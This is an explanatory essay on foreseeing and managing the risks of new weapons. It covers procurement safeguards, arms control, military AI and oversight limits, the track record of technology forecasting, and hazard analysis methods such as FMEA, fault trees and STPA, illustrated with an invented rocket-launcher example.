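# Foreseeing and managing the risks of new weapons: procurement safeguards, treaties and military AI

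## What can go wrong with a new weapon, and who can act on it

A new weapon can harm people its users never meant to harm, so armed forces and governments try to work out how it might fail before soldiers depend on it. They describe a feared failure in a failure scenario, a chain of events that runs from the first fault or mistake to the resulting harm. A government that takes a scenario seriously can adopt a procurement safeguard, which forbids its own military to develop, buy or field the weapon until the weapon meets a stated condition. It can also pursue arms control, which means agreeing limits with other states on developing, possessing or using the weapon.

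### Five kinds of failure

Failures differ in where the trouble starts. Past cases in *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, and in Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* (2018), an article built on an interview with the former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig, illustrate five kinds:

1. A part breaks. In 1979 a circuit in a ground station failed for a moment and helped to set off a false American alert of a Soviet nuclear attack.
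2. Sound parts interact badly. In 1991 the computer of a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, ran so long without a restart that its timing drifted, and the battery did not stop a Scud missile that killed 28 soldiers.
3. Physical effects exceed the prediction. The Castle Bravo nuclear test exploded with more force than its designers had estimated and contaminated over 600 people with fallout.
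4. Operators misread or over-trust the machine. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq a Patriot crew did not override their computer's wrong identification in time, and a missile killed two British airmen.
5. An accident, or a rival's reaction, escalates a conflict. In 1914 Germany's mobilisation plans were so intricate that the generals told the Kaiser he could not fight Russia without also involving France.

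Real accidents often combine these problems. The failed circuit of 1979 caused damage because training-tape data had entered the warning computers at the same moment. The crash of Air France flight 447, which killed all 228 people aboard, began with a minor sensor glitch. The autopilot switched itself off, and a junior pilot, suddenly flying by hand, pulled up until the aircraft stalled.

How investigators classify an accident tends to determine who has to change something. In 2017 the destroyer USS John McCain hit an oil tanker near the Strait of Malacca and ten sailors died. The Navy at first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems in the ship's navigation software. *Machine Failing* traces the disagreement to a narrow definition of software failure, under which code fails only if it does not meet its written requirements. Under that definition, misreading a confusing screen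 counts as the sailor's error, though some operator errors are better understood as design errors that an operator was the first to encounter.

Escalation differs from the other risks because it can happen even when every device works perfectly. Klare (2020), in *A Strategy for Reducing the Escalatory Dangers of Emerging Technologies*, describes a conventional strike on a radar or command centre that also serves nuclear forces. The state under attack may mistake the strike for the start of a nuclear war and launch its own weapons before it loses them. Testing the missile would not reveal this risk, because it depends on what the other side believes.

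### Accident, misuse and lawful harm

In an accident, a weapon produces a result that the people in charge did not want. One example is an unintended engagement, an attack on people or objects that the operators did not mean to attack. In misuse, someone intentionally causes forbidden harm with a working weapon, as when a soldier targets civilians.

Much of the suffering in war comes from lawful attacks that go as planned. The law of war, or international humanitarian law, limits violence without forbidding it. *The Challenges of Emerging Technologies* (Klare, 2018) summarises two of its basic duties: armed forces must distinguish combatants from civilians, and the civilian harm they cause must not be out of proportion to the military need for the attack. An attack that meets both duties can still kill civilians.

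Accidents, deliberate misuse and objectionable intended effects need different remedies. Better engineering reduces accidents but does little to stop a soldier bent on murder, which is a matter for discipline, criminal law and locks on the armoury. If people object to a weapon's ordinary, intended effects, the remaining remedy is to change the rules. Poison gas did much of what its makers wanted in the First World War, and states later signed the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibited its use in war. Sabotage has features of both misuse and accident. An enemy who feeds false examples to a learning system acts from malice, but the crew relying on that system experiences an accident. A design that tolerates bad data helps with both sabotage and accidents.

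### From research to upgrade

A weapon's life runs through research, requirement, development, test, production, fielding and upgrade, and somebody can impose a safeguard at every stage.

At the research stage, the funder can decline to start the work or steer it. As director of IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, Jason Matheny kept a checklist for new programmes, which Breaking Defense reproduces. Its questions include how long a rival state or a terrorist group would need to turn the technology into a weapon, whether the United States would regret the work if it leaked, and how foreign intelligence services might misread it.

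Next, officials write the requirement, the statement of what the weapon must do. A safety condition set at this stage shapes the whole design. *Machine Failing* cites a study of military aviation mishaps which found that 70 to 90 percent of safety decisions were made at the concept stage. During development, a contractor turns the requirement into a design, and engineers can carry out a hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways the design and its use could cause harm. Testing follows and should include an operational test, in which ordinary users try the weapon under realistic conditions. By this stage, lawyers should have completed a weapons review, a check on whether forces can use the weapon lawfully.

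Testers often find problems too late to fix them cheaply. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, tested an early Patriot interface and recalled that "an insect could land on it even and change the settings." He said that the Army had already spent the money, and that it fielded the interface anyway.

Buyers have further leverage over the maker at production because they can refuse to pay for large numbers until test results are good, but they do not always use it. The Army took delivery of nearly 10,000 augmented-reality headsets that did not meet soldiers' needs and will now go into storage, according to *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. That was more a waste of money than a safety failure, but building before the test results are in would put a hazardous weapon into service just as easily. At fielding,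 a named official can formally accept a known remaining hazard (risk acceptance), and commanders can restrict where and how crews use the weapon. Officials can reconsider these decisions when the weapon is upgraded. Before the Dhahran attack, specialists knew of the timing error and had written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they doubted that any crew would run the computer for so long.

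Scholars have argued for decades over whether such accidents are avoidable. Normal accidents theory holds that they are unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and pass trouble on quickly, because operators on the spot need freedom to diagnose a fault while the speed of events calls for central control. High reliability theorists point to organisations such as the US nuclear Navy, which have kept good safety records through experience, deference to expertise and close study of mistakes. *Machine Failing* objects that both schools start their analysis only after a system is fielded. It instead blames the "waterfall" method of development, in which each stage finishes before the next begins and the eventual users are consulted near the end. Its evidence is three accidents and one success, the software that a more iterative process produced for the 2021 Kabul airlift. Four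 cases can show how the waterfall method leads to accidents, but not how often it does. The study also allows that step-by-step development may suit hardware, whose faults are easier to predict.

The US is moving its buying rules away from the slow sequence, more for speed than for safety. Major US programmes take over 12 years on average to deliver a first capability. In November 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered an overhaul of the buying system and abolished the existing process for setting requirements. Defense Acquisition Magazine (2026) calls the replacement the Joint Force Requirements Process. Air Force Materiel Command describes the Air Force department's part of the overhaul as a move away from a "compliance-based process". An official of DISA, the Pentagon's information-technology agency, told industry that the agency needs to field prototypes and "accept more risk".

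Letting users try early versions could well make weapons safer, if the buyer then acts on what the users find. Starting with technology that does not yet work is different, and it has been common on the "middle tier" pathway, a fast route meant to finish within five years. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered this pathway between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technologies.

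### What buying rules and treaties can each do

A government can adopt procurement safeguards without any foreign government's consent. As the buyer, it can inspect a weapon's hardware and code, order more trials and withhold payment, so it can check details that a treaty inspector is unlikely to see. But it can also waive its own rules, and they bind only its own military, so even flawless rules would not protect it from a fault in a rival's early-warning computer.

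Arms control can reach the rival. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, limited their nuclear arsenals from 1972 and signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987, and Klare presents these measures as attempts to stop a conventional war from becoming a nuclear one by accident or misjudgement. Danzig's verdict is that nuclear arms control was laborious and imperfect but made the world safer on balance; he points to nine nuclear powers where many experts in the 1960s expected dozens. (Treaties were not the only thing holding the number down, so the comparison flatters them a little.)

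A treaty needs consent, though, and the states keenest on a weapon are often the least willing to give it. Parties also want a way to verify that the others comply. Inspectors can count missiles in silos, but AI and cyber weapons are much harder to count or monitor. Short of a verified treaty, a state can publicly restrain itself and hope that rivals follow, or rivals can exchange pledges that nobody can inspect but that each can punish the other for breaking. The nuclear analyst James Acton, whom Klare quotes, thinks a mutual promise not to hack nuclear command systems would work in the second way, because a state that detected an intrusion could retaliate.

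Fear of falling behind weakens both procurement rules and treaties. Klare compares the US defence strategy of 2018 with China's defence white paper of 2019 and finds that each government cites the other's conduct, or the pace of technology, as grounds for modernising faster. Officials who believe a rival is about to field something decisive will not want to delay a programme over an unfinished test, and diplomats who believe the same will not want to sign a treaty that gives up the option of fielding it themselves.

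### Preparing for malice, neglecting accident

Danzig questioned the reasoning behind that fear in *Technology Roulette* (2018), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He grants that the United States has good reasons to want better weapons than its rivals, but argues that superiority is not the same as security. Superiority is justified mainly as a way to deter attack, and deterrence "discourages malevolence, not inadvertence." The threat of retaliation has no effect on a software fault. New technologies also spread quickly to other states, whose safety standards are likely to be lower and worse funded. Each American advance is therefore likely to increase the risk of accidents somewhere, including accidents whose effects cross borders.

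Danzig therefore argues that the military should shift some of its immense effort from preparing for hostile acts to preparing for mistakes, both its own and other people's. He wants systems that fail less severely and recover more easily, and plans for coping with failures. He also wants the military to work with opponents on accident reporting, shared controls and contingency plans.

Danzig concedes that nobody can reliably estimate the risks of losing control, so his argument supports shifting some energy but doesn't establish how much. A planner who thinks a deliberate attack is far more likely than a catastrophic accident could accept every premise and still shift very little. Danzig's argument about timing is stronger. He points to the insecurity of digital systems as proof that restoring control once people depend on a technology is extremely costly and perhaps impossible.

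### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, made a more general version of that point about timing, now known as the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life people could still control it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes his description of the later stage: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". For a weapon, the early stage is the research programme or the draft requirement. By the late stage there are factories, trained crews, a doctrine built around the weapon, and contractors and officers with a stake in keeping it.

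Collingridge looked for ways to make mistakes survivable rather than concluding that control was hopeless. He suggested keeping several technical options open, preferring designs whose performance does not collapse after an error, and making decisions that people can later correct. Many small units leave more room for correction than a few very large ones.

Since 1980, societies have managed technological risks better than the starkest reading of the dilemma would suggest. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article on some forty years of environmental and safety regulation, finds that they have done well where a new technology does harm through a familiar mechanism, such as a known pollutant. They have also done well with civil aviation and, more controversially, nuclear power. Those systems are complex, but competent organisations run them, engineers can build in several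 layers of protection, and nearly everyone agrees that the danger needs controlling. The article finds that societies have had more trouble where the mechanism of harm is new, where the harm depends heavily on how people respond, or where the technology is a diffuse capability with no clear boundaries.

Nuclear weapons share some of civil aviation's advantages. In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Leveson (2019) argues that conservative design and the decision to keep software out of critical functions in nuclear command systems helped avoid catastrophe in the past. But the civilian record probably makes the military's prospects look better than they are, because airlines learn from flights every day, while a missile battery may go years without firing in combat. When it does fire, the enemy will be trying something the testers never thought of.

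Artificial intelligence has most of the features that make control difficult, and militaries are already adopting it. The US Defense Department's policy, Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. Some older weapons come close, such as Israel's Harpy drone, which can search an area for enemy radars and strike one on its own. Machine learning adds errors that no human would make. Danzig's interviewer, for example, imagines a system that mistakes construction workers carrying pipes for insurgents with rocket launchers.

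Keeping a human "in the loop" to make the final decision is the usual safeguard, but that person relies on the computers they are meant to oversee for information about the battle. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2025) reports concern among its science advisers that human control over nuclear decisions may be necessary but insufficient once AI can undermine the information people use to make them. Militaries also can't count on replacing flawed early systems when better ones arrive. *AI Accidents*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, warns that the machine-learning models of 2020 could still be in use decades from now, much as airlines and federal agencies still use COBOL, a programming language from 1960.

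## Forecasting which technologies will matter and how they will be used

Weapons stay in service for decades, so their buyers have to guess at wars far in the future. The US military builds ships to last 30 years and aircraft to last more than 20, as Danzig pointed out in *Driving in the Dark* (2011). Officials also want a single confident forecast because they have to draw up budgets, plan purchases and justify those plans to Congress, according to Cancian in *Forecasting the World of 2030-2040* (2022), a briefing from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

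Before any design exists, a forecaster has to estimate whether a technology will work by a certain date and how people will use it. Forecasters have been fairly good at predicting whether a technology will work, but much worse at predicting how it will be used. Most failure scenarios depend on use.

### Methods that need no design

The obvious method is to ask experts, but in a committee, senior or talkative members can sway the rest. To avoid this, researchers at RAND, a think tank that worked for the US Air Force, devised the Delphi procedure in the 1950s. Experts answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously, for example by naming the year in which they expect a technology to work. An organiser sends everyone a summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and the experts revise their answers over several rounds. The procedure yields a range of estimates and shows where disagreement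 remains. It can't supply knowledge that nobody on the panel has, and panellists may move their estimates towards the middle of the range without having learned anything.

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, describe a rare long-range test of the Delphi method. In 1981 a panel of forecasters considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. By 2011, 13 of the 18 predictions had proved right. That is better than the nine or so expected by chance, though the sample is small.

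Horizon scanning means continuously watching research papers, patents and commercial activity for early signs of new technology. In the Hoover Institution paper *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) think these sources give ample early warning of what is in development. Picking out the few items that matter is harder, since people tend to explain away oddities and a real breakthrough can at first look like a mistake or hype. A warning also has to reach someone who can act on it. The Chinese company DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in 2025 shocked US policymakers but not most AI researchers, who could see the progress in published work. Langan Riekhof and Lin blame a lack of regular contact between officials and researchers.

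Trend extrapolation extends a measured rate of change into the future. Its best-known success is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. A chip held several thousand around 1970, roughly 10 million in 2000 and over a billion by 2015. Forecasters go wrong when they apply one field's rate of change to another. O'Hanlon (2018), in *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020*, recalls that enthusiasts in the 1990s cited Moore's law and expected similarly fast progress in rockets and ground vehicles. Some thought new sensors would make the oceans transparent, although even the most penetrating light fades within 100 to 200 metres of water. Forecasters who follow a trend can also overlook other routes to the same result. After decades of cheaper computing, outsiders assumed that China could not build competitive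 AI without the best chips. US export controls cut Chinese engineers off from those chips, but the engineers tailored their software to the hardware they had.

War games put people in the roles of opposing commanders and make them respond to each other's moves. They can reveal a countermeasure or an overreaction that a panel considering the technology by itself would miss. But a single game shows only one way events could unfold, and it doesn't show how likely that outcome is. Red teaming is a related practice in which participants look for weaknesses by thinking as an adversary would. Langan Riekhof and Lin warn that such exercises fail when participants know too little about the rival's outlook and play the rival as if it thought the way they do.

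Planners also write descriptions of possible futures, called scenarios, and test their plans against them. In the 1960s the Pentagon under Robert McNamara measured most investments against one scenario, a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. RAND analysts later used software to generate thousands or millions of scenarios. Analysts can use a large set to find plans that fail easily, but they still have to decide which variables to include.

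### The record on feasibility

Few researchers have checked how accurate long-range technology forecasts turned out to be. Kott and Perconti, both leaders of the US Army Research Laboratory, searched publications from 1990 to 2000 for forecasts about 2020. They chose five sources, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. They drew 81 statements from these sources, mostly about ground warfare, such as a prediction that mortar rounds would be precision guided.

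A statement counted as entirely true if, by 2020, any technologically developed country had a system that had passed its qualifying tests, was on sale, or was in use, even experimentally. Ten senior Army scientists independently scored the statements in their own fields. They gave a statement 0 if it was not true at all, 0.20–0.25 if somewhat true, 0.50 if half true, 0.75–0.80 if mostly true and 1 if entirely true. When scorers disagreed, the study used the prevailing view, with special weight given to those who knew the field best.

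The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about gathering, processing and attacking information averaged 0.87 over 38 statements, while those about weapons with physical effects, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65 over 43. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance (P = 0.0044, or 0.035 if half-true statements count as failures). By a looser measure, 72 of the 81 statements pointed to research that was still active and promising, but a military can fund a promising line of research for decades without getting a weapon out of it.

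The average score of 0.76 in Kott and Perconti's study is much higher than the 14 percent success rate that an earlier study found for technology forecasts of 11 years or more, but much of the difference may come from how the two studies measured success. The earlier study counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened close to the predicted year. Kott and Perconti asked whether the technology existed by 2020, so something that arrived in 2001 would have received full marks.

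Some of the 81 statements were also easy to get right, such as the prediction, made around 2000, that armies would widely use computers on the battlefield. Others contradicted each other. The novelist expected an electromagnetic gun on an aerial gunship, while O'Hanlon expected no such guns on any ground or air platform. A planner who read both at the time would not have known which to believe, however well the whole set later scored.

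O'Hanlon, a defence analyst at the Brookings Institution, published his forecasts in a book in 2000 and assessed their accuracy himself in 2018. The Army laboratory's study took 33 of its statements from the same book, so the two records overlap. He rated 29 technologies by how much he expected them to advance by 2020. "Moderate" meant that performance would improve by a few percent, or at most a couple of tens of percent. "High" meant an improvement of perhaps 50 to 100 percent, and "revolutionary" meant that forces could do important things they could not previously attempt. He admits that the ratings are subjective.

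By his own count he kept 19 of the 29 grades, lowered seven and raised three. Both of his revolutionary grades, for computer hardware and software, stood, as did 17 of his 19 moderate grades. All eight of his high grades were wrong, because seven of those technologies advanced less than he expected and the eighth, robotics, advanced more. Someone who had graded every technology moderate would have matched 24 of the revised grades, five more than he did, but would have missed the advances in computers and robotics. A hit rate is therefore a poor measure of a forecast unless it gives extra weight to the changes that matter.

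O'Hanlon gives two reasons why he underrated robotics. He had examined technologies one at a time, so he missed what small, cheap processors would do when engineers put them into aircraft. He also did not foresee the wars after 2001, which gave the US military urgent reasons to use drones. His other large miss, which was not on his list, was the vulnerability to cyberattack that militaries created by building insecure computers into almost everything they operate. He thinks this may be the most consequential development of the whole period. Other writers in the 1990s had predicted computer viruses as weapons, but it was harder to predict how exposed militaries would leave themselves.

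Kott and Perconti regard a similar gap as the most serious limit of their own study, which did not count technologies that nobody had predicted. They also dropped forecasts too vague to score and all forecasts about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They turned statements that something was possible if research went well into flat predictions. They deliberately left out how armies would use the technology, because that depends on politics and war. This is sensible for research managers, but anyone trying to foresee accidents needs to predict where soldiers will fire a guided mortar round as well as whether it will work.

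### The record on use

Danzig cites a much more discouraging test, in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock put more than 27,000 questions about politics and economics to 284 experts over 15 years ending in 2003. Tetlock found little evidence that expertise made their forecasts better than those of amateurs or simple extrapolation. American defence planners in 1990 likewise failed to foresee the breakup of the Soviet Union, the speed of China's rise, or the long wars in Afghanistan and Iraq.

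Kott and Perconti conclude that the long-term future of technology is knowable, while Danzig assumes that long-term predictions will probably fail. These assessments conflict less than they seem to, because nearly all of Danzig's examples concern politics and war, which Kott and Perconti's study excluded. A military could forecast a tank's engine and armour quite accurately and still be wrong about where it would fight. The United States designed its armoured vehicles to fight the Soviet Union and then sent them to Iraq, where roadside bombs were a principal danger.

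Those bombs were an old technology, and so were the hobby drones that soldiers in Ukraine have used to direct artillery and drop grenades. Langan Riekhof and Lin therefore suggest that the greatest risk may be failing to anticipate new uses rather than new inventions. People do sometimes foresee a use, as the states that renounced gas shells in 1899 did. Forecasts can also get the timing wrong. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, at least five years earlier than American intelligence had expected.

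### Expert forecasts of AI

Recent forecasts of AI progress seem to have been too low. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", people with strong records at predicting events. The participants underestimated how fast AI would improve on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing systems. However, a high benchmark score does not guarantee reliable performance in combat.

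The tournament result can be consistent with the finding that information technologies are the easiest to forecast, although the two appear to conflict, because the Army laboratory's scoring mostly penalised forecasters for expecting too much. It usually did not penalise them for expecting too little. Militaries need to take underestimates more seriously, since officials who underestimate AI will write requirements and safeguards for systems weaker than the ones their forces, or their enemies, end up using.

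### Vivid scenarios

After a surprise, officials tend to call for more imagination, but imagination can mislead them too. In *Possible Is Not Plausible*, an article in the online magazine War on the Rocks, Arnold and Mauroni (2026) argue that frightening hypothetical attacks have displaced evidence in US policy on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They complain that AI-enabled bioweapons dominate the headlines while Russia is using the chemical chloropicrin in Ukraine. They trace the habit to the years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when writers from other fields came to lead the debate with untested scenarios. The Pentagon's budget for chemical and biological defence has stayed roughly flat for 20 years, so preparing for more imagined weapons leaves less money for each threat.

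Arnold and Mauroni want officials to stress-test the assumptions behind a scenario and to make more use of records of real incidents. One such record, a University of Maryland database on attacks and plots by non-state groups, lost its US government funding in 2024. Their complaint that speculative threats have taken money from existing defences is plausible, but they give no figures for how much. Past incidents also reveal little about kinds of attack that nobody has yet tried, and relying on history can cause false alarms. In 2002 US intelligence concluded that Iraq still had programmes for weapons of mass destruction, partly because Saddam Hussein had used such weapons before and had obstructed inspectors. The invading forces found no evidence of these programmes.

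By contrast, Chorev and Predd (2025) observe in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* that policymakers could have foreseen many of the forces behind past shocks, including the attacks of 2001 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Policymakers can prepare for a bad case without treating it as the likely one. A contingency plan or a stock of protective equipment may be worth having against an improbable attack, but rebuilding a whole force around that attack requires much better evidence.

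### Planning for forecasts to fail

Danzig would keep forecasting but make fewer decisions depend on it. He wants the military to buy faster and to choose more equipment with a short life, so that each purchase relies on a shorter forecast. He would also leave some choices, such as software, until late in development, and add an emergency channel for needs nobody expected. His main example is the MRAP, a truck built to survive roadside bombs. These bombs caused 50 to 80 percent of American deaths in Iraq between the summer of 2005 and the spring of 2008. All the major types of bomb had appeared by 2004 or 2005, but the Pentagon did not act on the request for MRAPs until late 2007. Short commitments also ease the Collingridge dilemma, because a buyer who expects to replace a weapon soon has less to lose by switching to another.

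Danzig also favours designs that can adapt. The B-52 bomber, "essentially a flying box", has carried weapons and flown missions its designers never imagined, while the F-22 fighter does one job superbly and would struggle with others. Detectors for biological attack have the same problem, because they look for known germs and an attacker could engineer a new one. He suggests regularly testing the blood of police officers and firefighters for signs of infection, which would work whatever the germ.

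His last remedy is diversity. The Army's MRAP for Iraq weighed 40,000 pounds, but the Marines wanted one closer to 16,000 pounds so that their helicopters could carry it. The disagreement gave the United States more options when it needed lighter vehicles for the fighting in Afghanistan, even though it had looked inefficient.

These remedies cost money and can reduce performance. Diversity means duplicating work and starting programmes that officials later cancel, which critics will call waste. Danzig also accepts that specialised designs win in some fights, such as combat between aircraft. He argues that slow evaluation can add risk because the world changes while officials deliberate. That is a good reason to worry about buying the wrong weapon, but a rushed programme has less time to find hidden defects. Adaptability can also weaken the assurance that testing provides. Danzig praises a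 research project on jamming equipment that would learn to counter new radio signals in the field, but equipment that changes its behaviour after testing no longer behaves exactly as it did when testers approved it.

### Judging a forecast

Before a forecast influences a purchase, officials can ask whether it is dated, specific, scored and tied to a decision. The claim that drone swarms will transform warfare is none of these. A better forecast, invented for illustration, would give a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2030 some army will publicly fly 100 armed drones under one operator while an opponent jams their radio links. This forecast has a date and is specific enough for an outsider to check whether it came true.

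Someone other than the forecaster should score the forecasts. The scorer should record developments that nobody predicted and compare the forecasts' accuracy with that of a simple rule such as "little will change". Forecasters should also state which decision each forecast affects. For example, a navy might decide in advance to pay for new defences against swarms if next year's estimate rises above 75 percent. If no estimate would change what the navy buys, the forecast does not help it choose.

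A warning can fail this test and still be right, so officials should ask whoever raised it to make it more specific before they discard it. In 2000, a vague worry about insecure computers in weapons would have been more useful than an exact forecast of engine efficiency.

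## Searching a design for ways it could fail

Once a weapon has a design, engineers can do a hazard analysis, usually with one of three methods. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), they take each part and trace the consequences of its failure. In fault tree analysis, they start with an accident they want to prevent and trace its possible causes. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), they look for commands that would be dangerous even if every part worked.

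An invented weapon shows how the procedures differ. A rocket sits on a truck, and a computer in the cab fires it by sending a signal to its motor. The signal has to pass two interlocks, devices that block an action until a condition is met. The key interlock passes the signal only after the commander turns a key, and the rail interlock passes it only when the crew have raised the launch rail. The accident to prevent is a launch the commander does not want.

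### Part by part, upwards

For an FMEA, engineers list the parts, write down each way a part could fail, and trace the effect upwards to the whole weapon. A few rows for the truck might look like this:

| Part | How it fails | Effect on the weapon | Would the crew notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key interlock | Contacts weld together | Signal passes without the key; only the rail interlock still protects | Not until someone tests it |
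| Key interlock | Contacts corrode and never close | Rocket will not fire | Yes, when they try to fire |
| Rail interlock | Sticks in the "raised" position | Signal passes with the rail down; only the key interlock still protects | Probably not |
| Computer | Sends a stray firing signal | None, as long as either interlock works | Only if the computer logs it |

No single failure in the table launches the rocket. The last column is probably the most useful. Welded contacts give no sign of trouble, so the crew could drive for months with one working interlock instead of two. An engineer who sees that row will ask for a regular test.

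FMEA is weak at assessing combinations of failures because analysts consider one failure at a time. They can fill hundreds of rows and still not learn how likely a stray signal is to arrive when two interlocks are broken.

### From the feared event, downwards

In the early 1960s the US Air Force wanted to know how likely its Minuteman nuclear missiles were to launch by accident. H. Watson and A. Mearns of Bell Telephone Laboratories developed the fault tree to examine the missile's launch control system, according to Ericson (1999). Engineers in nuclear power, aerospace and chemicals later adopted the method, and IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* notes that many safety standards now require it.

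The analyst writes the feared event at the top of a page, asks what could directly cause it, and then asks the same about each cause. The analyst joins causes with an OR gate if any one of them is enough, and with an AND gate if all of them must be present. For the truck, an unwanted launch requires a stray firing signal, a failed key interlock and a failed rail interlock, so an AND gate joins these three. The key interlock could fail because of welded contacts or a short circuit around them, so an OR gate joins those two causes.

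Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan*, a Minuteman document from 1963, lists three routes to an accidental launch. The launch sequence could start when it should not, random failures could set off the launch events directly, or the sequence could start partway through after random failures had completed the earlier steps. Someone working up from a list of parts could easily miss the last route, because an error and several failures have to combine to produce it.

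For rare events, the analyst adds probabilities at an OR gate and multiplies them at an AND gate. Suppose each of the truck's two interlocks fails to stop one stray signal in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both will fail to stop one signal in a million.

The risk also depends on how long a fault goes unnoticed. Boeing assumed that a fault lasted 48 hours if normal maintenance would find and repair it, and until the next scheduled maintenance if no monitor could detect it. Two faults that occur at rates λ₁ and λ₂ and last for times τ₁ and τ₂ overlap at a rate of roughly λ₁λ₂(τ₁ + τ₂). If each of two interlocks breaks once in 1,000 days and the crew repair it within two days, both will be broken at the same time about once in 700 years. If the same interlocks go unchecked for six months at a time, this will happen about once in eight years.

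Boeing's ground rules also limited what the trees could show. Engineers were to assume that failures were random and to begin with the system "as designed, properly connected and properly operated". These starting assumptions therefore excluded mistakes in the design and incorrect use of the equipment by its crew.

### When one cause defeats both interlocks

The figure of one in a million holds only if the interlocks fail independently. Suppose instead that 5 percent of each interlock's failures come from something that disables both, such as rainwater in a shared junction box, or a technician who makes the same wiring mistake twice in one afternoon. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. If p is the chance that one interlock fails and β is the share of failures that strike both, then:

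chance that both fail = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 0.001 and β = 0.05, the shared cause contributes 0.00005 and coincidence contributes 0.0000009. The total is about 5 in 100,000, or about fifty times one in a million. The shared cause accounts for only 5 percent of each interlock's failures but 98 percent of the double failures.

Boeing's engineers knew about this problem in 1963. Their plan warns that simple multiplication always understates the danger when the same failure appears on two branches that meet at an AND gate, and that analysts must not drop a shared failure just because it is rare compared with the other failures on its branch. Analysts could correct the error exactly by simplifying the logic before putting in numbers, or take a cautious shortcut and treat the shared failure as certain on every branch but one. For the truck, the shortcut gives about one in 1,000, which is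 twenty times too high.

Adding a third interlock of the same kind would hardly help. The chance of all three failing would be one in a billion if the failures were independent, but it stays at 5 in 100,000 if the rainwater reaches all three. Making the interlocks different helps more, for instance by using one electrical and one mechanical interlock in separate boxes. Proving them independent is harder still. Even if only one failure in 1,000 is shared, the true chance of both failing is double the one in a million that the designer claims, and few programmes will see enough failures to measure a share that small.

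Shared causes of failure often lie in management. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, gives the example of the chemical plant at Bhopal in India, where a gas leak killed thousands of people in 1984. The plant had many layers of protection, but flawed design, poor maintenance and pressure to save money had undermined them, and someone had switched off the refrigeration. An analyst who had multiplied the layers' failure rates would have judged the plant very safe.

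### When nothing is broken

Some accidents involve no failed part. Leveson, an engineering professor at MIT, describes a test conducted while Navy aircraft were ferrying missiles. A pilot aimed at the aircraft in front, as he had been told to, and tried to fire a dummy missile. Apparently nobody involved knew that the software would switch to a different missile if the selected one was badly placed. An antenna was between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile instead.

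Leveson developed STPA to find accidents like this before they happen. She treats safety as a matter of control: commanders control crews through orders and training, crews control software through their consoles, and software controls hardware through signals. Each controller relies on feedback to know what is going on. Pereira, Lee and Howard (2006), in *A System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis Methodology for a Non-advocate Safety Assessment*, set out the steps. Analysts list the hazards and draw a diagram of every command and every piece of feedback. For each command, they ask whether harm could follow if:

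- nobody gives the command when it is needed;
- somebody gives it when it is unsafe;
- it comes too early, too late or out of order;
- it stops too soon.

They then go through the actual design to see whether each dangerous case could arise, and recommend changes where it could.

On the truck, the command to examine is "hold", which the commander uses to call off a launch. Suppose the crew have turned the key, raised the rail and pressed the fire button, and the computer is keeping the order waiting until the radar has a clear track. The commander learns that the target is friendly and presses "hold". The programmers wrote "hold" to block only new orders, so the waiting order remains, and the screen does not show it. A few seconds later the track clears and the rocket launches, even though both interlocks worked correctly. The remedy is to make "hold" delete any waiting order and to make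 the screen show when one is waiting.

An experienced analyst could have put this case in a fault tree, but only after thinking of it. Pereira and colleagues complain that the fault tree method doesn't help analysts decide which causes to include or when the tree is finished. STPA has an advantage here because it is finished when the analysts have examined every command in the diagram, although the analysis will miss any command left out of the diagram.

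The analysts' worked example is a fictional missile interceptor with a "fire enable" command, which makes the launch station accept launch instructions. The software may send this command only while the radar has an "active" track. The specification did not clearly define "active", so the analysts asked the developers and learned that operators could switch off every rule for retiring old tracks. With those rules off, a mistaken "weapons free" order would enable a launch with no threat in the sky. Routine tests, which use a simulator in place of the missile, created a second risk. If somebody connected a real interceptor, the launch station took a short time to report the change, and a test command sent during that delay could reach the live weapon.

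### The missile defence assessment

The US Missile Defense Agency used the method on its real system, which joined radars, ship-based sensors, fire-control computers and interceptors that separate programmes had developed. Each programme had its own safety staff, but the agency was worried about the risk created by connecting the components.

According to Leveson's *An STPA Primer* (2013), two people carried out the analysis in 2003, after the system had already been through the standard hazard analyses. In three months they found so many flaws that the agency delayed deployment by six months to fix them. Leveson adds in *Engineering a Safer World* that they found ways the system could launch by accident that earlier analyses had missed. Some involved broken components, and in others every component met its specification but the combination was dangerous.

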